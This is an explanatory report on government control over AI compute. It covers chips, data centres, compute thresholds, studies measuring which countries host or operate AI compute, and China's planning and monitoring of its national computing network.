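# Government control over AI data centres and chips, and how it differs across countries

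## What AI compute is and why governments look to it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the hardware that supplies it. Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the largest data centres that hold such chips draw as much electricity as a city. Compute governance means using rules about chips, data centres and cloud services to influence how companies develop and use AI. It interests people who worry about the safety of advanced AI because a government that can monitor, ration or switch off the hardware has a means of controlling AI that it lacks with software.

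Governments differ greatly in how much control they have over AI compute. The United States hosts more of it than any other country but leaves it to private companies. China's government has unusual control over the country's computing infrastructure. Most other countries host little AI compute or depend on foreign firms for it.

### From chip to cloud

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI needs, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Many are GPUs (graphics processing units), which developed from video game chips. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company NVIDIA, performs about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second.

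Chips sit in servers. One H100 server holds eight H100 chips and two ordinary processors, and draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. It fills a whole rack, which is about the size of a fridge, and is sold as a single machine. A data centre houses the racks and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Less than half of the electricity in an AI data centre reaches the chips themselves, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

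The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centres. The largest it knew of in November 2026 was Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. The site could supply about 1,037 megawatts (MW) to its computing hardware, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Many AI developers rent their computers from cloud providers, companies that sell time on the machines in their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Rivals even rent to each other. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, with more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs and 300 MW of power, according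 to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. A government that wants to know what a chip is being used for may therefore have to ask its owner, the company renting it, or both.

### Training and inference

Training produces a model. Chips process a huge amount of text and other data, and software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one of these calculations per second, they would need about 400 million years to finish.

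Inference is running the finished model for users. One chatbot reply takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a single training run uses as much compute as roughly a trillion replies. But popular services send a great many replies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, and a model's final training run is only a small part of the research and development half, since most of that goes to experiments and unreleased models.

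Training a large model is easier to control than running a finished one, because training needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, usually in one place and for weeks or months. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and anyone who obtains the parameters, by download or theft, can run it elsewhere.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

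*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest case for governing AI through compute. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them at almost no cost. Compute is a physical good, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make it governable.

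AI compute is detectable. Epoch AI's analysts look in satellite images for cooling units with rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large patch of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's size. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. However, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the group's database, which focuses on the biggest sites, covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. The analysts also sometimes cannot tell who is using a building they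 have found.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. After the Colossus 1 deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, Fortune (2026) reported. The press release contained no such condition, and Euronews (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether the contract does. Whatever the contract allows, SpaceX controls the building and could physically cut off access. Nobody has that kind of control over an algorithm once it is public. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

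The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and manufacturers publish how fast each one is. Talent is very hard to measure, and citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher can do. Published chip speeds still need careful reading. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but that speed assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves such figures because, as far as it knows, most frontier training doesn't use sparsity. This gives the figure of about 10¹⁵ used above. The same chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, so a rule that counts operations has to account for their precision.

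Finally, the supply chain for the chips is concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In October 2022 the United States used this concentration to bar the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations and restrict the equipment for making them. Sastry and colleagues also put NVIDIA's share of the data-centre GPU market at more than 90%. That figure dates from early 2024 and leaves out other kinds of AI chip. Google and Amazon design their own, and a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

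Sastry and colleagues grade compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

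These grades are judgements, not measurements, and several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and two others who worked on the paper raise this point themselves in a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and call suspicion about it healthy. The last column explains much of the paper's argument. A finished model is hard to find and easy to copy, so rules that apply only once a model is in use may come too late for the most severe risks. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments also need some control over development, and that compute offers the most practical way to get it.

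### What a government can do with it

The paper sorts the uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. A law that requires safety measures during training achieves little if the regulator never learns that a firm has broken it. Governments could require cloud providers to report very large customers, or track each AI chip from factory to data centre in a registry. They could also get some indication of whether a cluster is training a model or serving users without reading anyone's data, because serving users creates constant internet traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site.

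Allocation means changing who gets compute, and so which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Export controls withhold chips from rivals, while public computing programmes give academics access to machines they could not afford. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that governments consider steering compute towards defensive work, such as protection against cyberattacks, so that defences are ready before the threats emerge.

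Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks the rules. In the simplest form, the cloud provider shuts down the offending system. Other proposals would build the rule into the hardware. Chips could refuse to form high-speed links with more than a set number of others, which would make them useless for a large training run. Alternatively, a run could require digital approval from several parties before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. In 2024, chips that limited their links in this way did not exist, and the approval scheme was described as speculative.

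The categories overlap, since cutting off compute to a company that breaks the rules is both allocation and enforcement. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable. A registry of every chip, or an off switch for every data centre, would give a bad government a lot of power.

### How large is a dangerous training run?

Rules of this kind have to specify which training runs they cover. They usually do so with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before it begins, when there is no finished model to test, but compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. The two thresholds that recur in law are 10²⁵ FLOP, from the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP, from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

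What it takes physically to reach them is a matter of simple arithmetic:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in practice they achieve only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, using chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, the chips draw about 45 MW. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP under the same conditions needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW.

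The speed is that of an H100. The power figure is reasonable but on the low side. An H100 server draws 1.28 kW per chip before cooling, and Colossus 1 works out at just under 1.4 kW per chip for the whole site. Applying Epoch AI's standard allowances for networking and cooling to the server's maximum draw would give 1.7 to 2 kW per chip, or 56 to 65 MW for the site.

Newer chips change the result far more than that. A Rubin GPU reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of them into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. With the other assumptions unchanged:

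| Chip and number format | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,000 | 45 MW | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 16,000 | 23 MW | 1,600 | 2.3 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 8,000 | 20 MW | 800 | 2 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,800 | 4.6 MW | 180 | 0.5 MW |

The Rubin rows use the manufacturer's figures, and utilisation could well be lower in practice. At 20% utilisation, every number in the table would double. The trend is still clear. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six racks of Rubin chips could handle a training run of that size.

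None of the sites in the table is easy to spot from outside. Epoch AI warns that data centres below about 100 MW are harder to find, and even the 45 MW site is less than half that size. A local utility would certainly know about a 45 MW customer, but a half-megawatt site may not stand out at all.

Very large sites, by contrast, are easy to see, but it is hard to tell from outside what their chips are doing. Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the whole site worked on one 8-bit training run at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day. A satellite image cannot show whether the site spent the day on such a run or on answering chatbot users.

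How much this weakens the case for compute governance depends on which models a government worries about. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) concede that any fixed level of ability needs less compute each year, and so becomes harder to detect. They expect that only a few developers will have the most capable models for as long as more compute keeps making models better. The trend so far is consistent with this, as the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Those developers will still need very large sites. To find a training run that only just crosses a fixed threshold, a government would have to rely on chip sales records and reports from cloud providers. Some researchers also doubt that dangerous AI will need large sites at all.

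## What counts as control over a data centre, and which countries have it

A government that wants a cloud provider to report on its customers, or to stop a training run, needs some power over the provider or its machines. Often several governments have partial power over the same data centre. For example, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion project sponsored by the emirate's government, is located in Abu Dhabi and is meant to keep sensitive government data there. But the American company Oracle runs the cloud, and its more than 4,000 GPUs come from NVIDIA, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index of government-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS. Whether Abu Dhabi controls this data centre depends on whether control is defined by where the machines are, who runs them or who supplies the chips.

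### Six layers of control

A state can have control over a data centre in at least six ways, and it can have one without the others. It can control the territory the data centre stands on, own the company that operates it, have legal authority over that company, control the supply of the data centre's chips, know what the data centre is running, or have the practical ability to stop it.

The host country has the most direct power over a data centre because the building is on its territory. It can inspect the building, refuse it an electricity connection or send in the police. International law accepts that a state has authority over what happens within its borders, which lawyers call the territorial principle.

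The operator, the company that runs the machines or sells time on them, often comes from another country. Under the nationality principle in international law, a state can also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe operators as "jurisdictional hooks" through which a government can reach data centres on foreign soil. They add that a legal claim alone does not give a government control. Several governments may have claims on the same site, and which one prevails depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates.

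A government still needs a law to exert control through a company's ownership of a data centre. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to help state intelligence work, including abroad, as Tech Policy Press explains. Both laws are about information, and a law that lets the police read a customer's files doesn't necessarily let a ministry halt that customer's training run.

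A government whose companies supply the chips can block further sales, but this has much less effect on chips already delivered. Chinese cloud providers bought some of NVIDIA's A100 chips before American export controls took effect, and in October 2023 customers could still rent A100s in nine places in China.

Knowledge is probably the layer of control that governments most often lack. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins asked ten experts how many AI chips the big cloud providers had in each location. None could or would give a number, including the three who worked for such providers. Norway requires data centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. This gives the government some knowledge but no new power to stop what it finds.

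The practical ability to stop a system is also separate from the legal right to do so. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. The host country can cut off the electricity, and the operator can close a customer's account from another continent. A foreign government usually has to work through a company, but this can be very effective even if nobody enters a data centre. In 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide, according to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch", though the incident also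 drew attention to what such models might be able to do.

### The first census

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins were the first to map the territorial layer. Companies keep their chip numbers secret, so the researchers used information available to any customer. Cloud providers divide their services into cloud regions, each a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, and customers must choose a region when they rent AI chips. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of three US providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and noted which regions offered any of five NVIDIA chips.

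Researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. China had 27 of them and the United States 22, leaving 52 in the rest of the world.

The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had at least one region with the A100, from 2020, or the H100, from 2023. These chips were suitable for training large models, and the researchers call the countries hosting them the "Compute North". Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had nothing newer than the V100, from 2017, which is too slow to train a large model but adequate for running many finished ones. This group included Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland. All other countries formed the "Compute Desert", where none of the six providers rented out AI chips.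 Most of these countries are poor, but they also included Norway, Belgium and the United Arab Emirates.

The division affects what a government can regulate. A country in the Compute North could require an audit of the data and algorithms before a developer trains a model there. A country in the Compute South could decide which finished models run within its borders, but would have little influence on how companies make them. The Desert countries can do neither. Power over training may be limited even in the North. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that developers can usually send training work to American regions with little loss of performance, so a country that imposes a demanding audit could drive the training elsewhere.

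The census doesn't count chips, which is a serious weakness. A region with a few dozen old GPUs scores the same as one with tens of thousands of new ones, so China's lead over the US of 27 regions to 22 is weak evidence that it has more computing power. Eight of the American regions offered the H100 and none of the Chinese ones did. The interviewees also expected American regions to have more chips of any given type.

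It also leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself, companies' private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland counts as part of the Desert, although European governments jointly run a supercomputer there, LUMI in Kajaani, with 11,912 GPUs from NVIDIA's competitor AMD. The map also goes out of date quickly. The United Arab Emirates was in the Desert in 2023 but now has the Oracle cloud in Abu Dhabi.

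### Three tests of compute sovereignty

The same researchers took a second census at the end of 2024, adding three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine firms it covered together had about 70% of the world market. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) uses this census to study the broader question of compute sovereignty, which is the degree to which a state can decide how the compute it depends on is used. The paper tests this at three levels: whether a country has AI compute on its territory, whether its own companies run the data centres, and whether its own companies supply the chips.

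This time there were 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* (2025). Far fewer countries pass the second and third tests than the first:

| Test | Countries that pass |
|---|---|
| AI compute on its territory | 33, of which 24 have chips suitable for training |
| Data centres run by a domestic provider | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
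| Chips from a domestic supplier | The United States and China |

According to some reports of the study, 32 countries pass the first test. In South America only Brazil passes it, and in Africa only South Africa. Argentina, Chile and Peru, which the first census had put in the Compute South, are no longer included.

American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. The United States hosted 26 of the regions and China 22, which left 84 in the rest of the world. American or Chinese companies ran at least 78 of those 84, since European companies ran only six in total. The European Union hosted 27 regions, more than the United States, but American or Chinese companies ran at least 21 of them.

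The study probably makes domestic providers look rarer than they are. It covers only nine large companies, three of them European, so no more than five countries could have passed the second test. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningfully to their home markets. Richardson and colleagues looked for such companies. In each of several countries, including India, Taiwan and South Korea, they found more than $10 billion of existing or planned data centres with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. For many projects, though, they couldn't identify any operator.

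American companies dominate AI chips almost completely. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that they made more than 95% of the AI accelerators in the study. This can't be a share of all the chips in use, because the study records which types are on offer and not how many. Even Chinese providers used NVIDIA chips in 16 of the 19 AI regions they ran outside China.

A country can pass all three tests and still depend on other countries. The United States would do badly on a test of domestic manufacture because its chip designers rely on TSMC, which uses Dutch machines. CNAS concludes that no country can fully control everything that goes into frontier AI.

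Hawkins and colleagues say that the right test of control depends on what a government wants. If it wants to inspect or stop a training run, where the data centre is and who operates it matter most, because the company that designed the chips does not usually run them. The origin of the chips matters more to a government that fears losing access to AI.

### How much compute each country has

Counting regions shows which countries have some AI compute, but not how much. A common estimate is that the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses these figures, and CNAS also puts the two countries' combined share at 90%. Africa and Latin America together have about 3%, according to Brookings.

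The CNAS figure comes from work by Konstantin Pilz and others for Epoch AI, and CSET's numbers match it. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues describe how they gathered public information on 500 AI supercomputers, meaning large clusters of AI chips, and added up the computing speed of each country's clusters. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world total. Chinese clusters are especially hard to find, so China's share is the less certain of the two.

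Another widely used figure for the United States, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, is just 54%. It measures the country's share of capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that the biggest cloud and internet companies use. Many of the servers in them store files or run websites and aren't used for AI, so the American share of AI chips can be much higher than 54% without the two sources contradicting each other.

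Other measures give different results. The World Bank reports that the United States hosted half of the world's secure internet servers in 2024. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a count in which China had the most machines on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers. Most machines on the list were not designed for training AI.

| What is counted | United States | China |
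|---|---|---|
| Computing speed of known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Capacity of hyperscale data centres, 2025 | 54% | – |
| Secure internet servers, 2024 | 50% | – |
| Number of TOP500 supercomputers, 2022 | 25% | 32% |
| Number of cloud regions with AI chips, 2024 | 20% | 17% |

The first row is the most relevant to compute governance, even though its data are patchy, because it is the only one that measures how much AI computing each country could do. The last row mostly reflects how many cities a cloud provider wants to serve.

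All of these are shares by location. Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much compute the US government could reach if it also used its authority over American companies abroad. They collected public reports on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, existing and planned, with a total value of $360 billion. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the value, and 56% of the value among projects for AI. Chinese companies operated 5% of the value. The researchers then added the American share of foreign data centres to Synergy's figure for data centres at home:

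0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

That gives the United States a possible legal hold on about 76% of the world's compute, or 80% with the figure for AI projects.

The researchers call this a rough first estimate. They use money as a stand-in for computing power. They found no operator for 36% of the investment, so the American share could be too low. It could also be too high, because they found projects by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign compute", including partnerships with large companies, which may have turned up more American partners than a neutral search would have. Chinese data centres are also under-reported, and very few of them are likely to have American operators.

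Different starting figures give nearly the same result. If 75% of AI compute is in the United States and 15% is in China, only 10% is anywhere else. If American firms run 56% of that 10% and nothing in China, about 81% of the world's AI compute is either in the United States or run by American firms elsewhere. On these figures, authority over American companies abroad adds only about six percentage points to the 75% on American soil. It matters much more to the host countries, because it covers over half of their AI compute.

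### Private and public owners

Most AI compute belongs to companies. In the dataset of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, the private share of computing speed rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell to less than 20%. Many of the largest clusters in 2019 were scientific machines, but companies have since built far larger ones for commercial AI.

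In Richardson and colleagues' data on countries outside the United States, private projects, public projects and public-private partnerships appeared in similar numbers. These numbers don't show how compute is divided, because a university supercomputer counts the same as a vast commercial campus. The data also leave out the United States, which has most of the private compute.

Governments have been trying to catch up. CNAS tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, 59% of which are for infrastructure, and counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Outside the ten biggest spenders, though, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. By comparison, the NZ Herald reported that five American companies pledged to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, much of it on AI infrastructure. Colossus 1 in Memphis has about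 50 times as many GPUs as the Abu Dhabi cloud's 4,000 or so, though most of Colossus 1's are older and slower.

A government can help fund an AI project without owning the chips. South Korea's government helped pay for a Korean language model called A.X K1, but SK Telecom, which led the work, bought the GPUs itself. A government can also influence privately owned data centres, especially in China, where the state has ways to direct companies without owning them.

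### Three hard cases

When an American cloud provider runs a data centre in the Netherlands, the Dutch government controls the territory, and Dutch and European law apply to the site. The US government has authority over the company. The company can best see what its customers are doing and can cut off any customer's access.

This arrangement may have a safety advantage, because either government could in principle have a dangerous AI system in the data centre shut down. The Dutch could go to the site, and the Americans could give the company an order. Keeping a service running is harder, because it needs the consent of everyone who could stop it. Lawfare reports that the prospect of American companies "pulling the plug" on European clients, including critical infrastructure, now drives the EU's concerns about digital sovereignty. The Dutch government could seize the building, but would probably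 struggle to run the data centre without the operator's staff and software.

Cloud companies first offered data residency, a promise to store European data in Europe, but under that arrangement the operator can still switch off the service. Many governments now insist on full operational control, and in some cases on majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products, which Stanford HAI finds increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

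A government can also be a foreign cloud provider's customer. The Oxford Internet Institute noted in 2023 that two British intelligence agencies, GCHQ and MI5, reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform. Britain passes the territorial test because it has chips suitable for training on its soil, but none of the nine providers in the Oxford study is British. If the agencies encrypt their data and hold the only keys, neither Amazon nor anyone who orders Amazon to hand over the data can read it. S&P Global calls encryption and key management crucial to sovereignty for this reason. However, encryption can't stop a provider from closing an account, and it protects only the customer's own data. A government may have strong control over its files in a data centre without knowing what other customers are training there.

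France has the opposite arrangement. Mistral, a French AI company, is building what France calls Europe's largest AI data campus, in partnership with NVIDIA, according to Quartz. If Mistral operates the site, then the territory, the operator and the legal authority over it are all French. The government could demand information about a training run or stop one, if French law gives it the power. France still fails the third Oxford test because the chips are American. NVIDIA's only serious rival, AMD, is also American, and most of the servers that hold the chips come from Dell and Supermicro, which are American too.

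If the United States stopped selling AI chips to France, the ones Mistral had already installed would keep working, as the A100s in China did. But a frontier developer needs newer chips every few years, and Mistral would have nowhere else to buy comparable ones.

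## How the Chinese state oversees AI computing

China is one of only two countries that have AI compute on their territory, domestic companies to run it and domestic chip suppliers. Its government directs the industry more closely than most governments do. Officials plan where data centres go, state-owned companies build many of them, and data centres that receive public money face conditions on which chips they use. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide. But private companies own much of China's compute, and some of the compute they use is abroad.

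### Deciding where data centres go

In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a plan to move computing work from the crowded coast to inland regions with plentiful renewable energy and cooler weather. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as the fourth Chinese project of its kind, after schemes that carry water, electricity and gas across the country. The plan names eight regions as hubs, with ten data centre clusters within them. Three hubs cover the rich areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The other five are inland, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou, and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing. In several hubs, a provincial official leads the group in charge of construction.

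Siting rules support the plan. Under the government's *Special Action Plan for Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centres* (2024), new large data centres should go first to the ten clusters, and work that doesn't need an instant response should move west. A city whose data centres have been running for over a year with less than half of their rack space in use should "in principle" plan no more large ones, which leaves local officials some room. The government wanted the hub regions to receive at least 60% of all new compute by the end of 2025. These conditions concern location, occupancy and efficiency, not the AI models that a data centre will train or run.

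The United States has nothing similar. The location of American data centres depends mostly on private investors and local permits, as American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* points out.

### State builders and public money

Three state-owned telecoms operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are among the largest investors in East Data, West Computing. They also own much of the network that connects the hubs. China Mobile alone has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That is nearly seven times the power available to the hardware at Amazon's Indiana site, the largest known in November 2026. Much of the contracted capacity may not be running yet.

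Private companies invest in the hubs too, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Amazon's cloud business has also invested in the Ningxia hub.

The government has more direct control over state-owned operators such as China Mobile. Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in the draft report *China's AI Policies* that special commissions manage the government's stakes in these companies and influence their goals as a shareholder would. Officials can therefore steer what the companies build without writing a rule for the whole industry.

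State banks and funds also finance AI computing. The Bank of China and its partners plan to provide at least 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) to the computing industry between 2026 and 2030, and to support at least 100 major AI data centres, according to the Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily (2026). Under a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, provinces are expected to contribute their own money.

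Local governments also subsidise users through compute vouchers, which pay part of the bill when a company rents AI chips. The central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and many cities and provinces now issue them. They typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost, according to American Affairs. Xiamen offered to pay up to half of a company's bill, to a maximum of 1 million yuan a year (Xiamen Municipal Government, 2024).

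Vouchers give officials information as well as influence. In Jiangxi province, companies, universities and research institutes redeem them through the province's computing platform, under its *Measures for Managing Compute Vouchers*. Applicants must be registered in the province, have no ties to the supplier and not appear on a government blacklist of seriously untrustworthy organisations. To get the discount, a company has to tell the government whose machines it is renting, which this scheme does not require of companies that pay full price.

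### Directions on which chips to buy

The government at first encouraged data centres to use Chinese chips, and now requires it of those with public funding. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. Beijing's vouchers refund 40% of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30% of the cost of foreign compute.

New guidelines in 2025 required any data centre with government support to use only domestic chips, and projects already under way to replace foreign ones, according to Tao (2025) in *China's AI compute centers*. In June 2026 the government was drafting a five-year plan worth about $295 billion for a national network of AI data centres using 80% Chinese technology, Constantin (2026) reported in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*.

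The 2025 guidelines apply to data centres that take state support, so a company that pays for its own buildings and electricity has more choice of chips. Foreign chips also remain common enough for local officials to count them. A reporting form Xiamen issued in November 2025 has separate boxes for a customer's use of domestic chips and NVIDIA chips.

### The national computing network

In April 2026 China's leaders made a national computing network one of six infrastructure priorities, alongside networks for water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. The network is meant to join separate data centres into a system that people can use much as they use the electricity grid. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout of the eight hubs, the ten clusters and three new zones that coordinate computing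 with power supply. More than 70 high-capacity data links now connect hubs and important regions.

The government has also approved 17 regional nodes for "computing interoperability", which appear to be the regional platforms described in the industry ministry's *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* (2025). Under the plan, each pool of computing resources gets a standard code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. Regional platforms use the codes to find machines, check whether they are available and match them with customers. This system would resemble the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed, except that it identifies pools of machines rather than individual chips.

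So far the network is much better at listing computing resources than at moving work between them. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, set out three stages in July 2026. In the first, engineers enter the country's computing resources into a single database that updates in real time, and he said about 70% were already in it. The second, over the next five years, should let selected companies share computing tasks, and the third should let any user's work move freely between providers. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reported that the last stage could take one or two decades.

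The difficulties are partly technical. A program written for one company's chips may not run on another's, and some data centres lack the software that incoming work needs. Sending data over long distances is also expensive. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit per second between east and west rents for about 160,000 yuan a month, and that such charges make up 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. Data from Qingyang, in Gansu, travels west to Lanzhou before going to the coast.

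Government bodies and companies are also building several networks in parallel. In January 2026 the ministry's research academy, CAICT, described the result as a patchwork of separate regional and industry networks. Users still had trouble finding compute and moving work to it, according to CAICT's *Research Report on the Architecture of the Computing Internet* (2026).

In June 2026 the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, while the agency coordinates and gives policy guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The plan does not involve nationalising data centres.

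### What the government can see

At a conference in September 2026, the industry ministry announced that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing power nationwide. The monitoring runs through the China Computing Platform, a service that central and local governments founded with state-owned companies and private investors. The platform connects to those that provinces run.

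*First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that only ten of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions had joined the platform by August 2025, and that the operators expected the rest to join by 2028. The ministry's announcement that all 31 were connected came about two years ahead of that schedule. The announcement may have been slightly premature, because Xinhua wrote a week later that the platform was still "steadily connecting" the regions.

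Before the platform, officials lacked a clear count of the country's computing resources, and their data arrived late. The platform now lets them count those resources and monitor how they are running, CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told Xinhua. The platform also has a marketplace with more than 10,000 registered companies, over 200 providers and about 2,000 products. The industry newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026) lists policymaking, industry regulation and innovation as the purposes of the monitoring data, and does not mention AI safety. Its list of next steps includes nationwide scheduling, the power to assign work to particular data centres.

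National officials have described the data only in general terms, but a technical manual from Xiamen shows what one city collects. The city's *Unified Interface Document* (2025) tells data centres how to send daily reports to its computing platform:

| Subject | What data centres report |
|---|---|
| Chips | The brand, model and speed of every AI chip card, and the server that holds it |
| Customers | Each company's name, registration number and industry |
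| Load | Each customer's use of GPUs, memory, storage and network, hour by hour |
| Contracts | The price, dates and purpose, with files attached |
| Jobs | No field for the model, or for whether the work is training or inference |

The city can therefore see capacity, load and customers, but not the jobs themselves. To report purpose, a data centre chooses from 13 codes, such as "smart healthcare" or "smart agriculture", none of which means developing a general-purpose AI model. The data centre could give more detail in a free-text description, but the manual doesn't specify what to write there.

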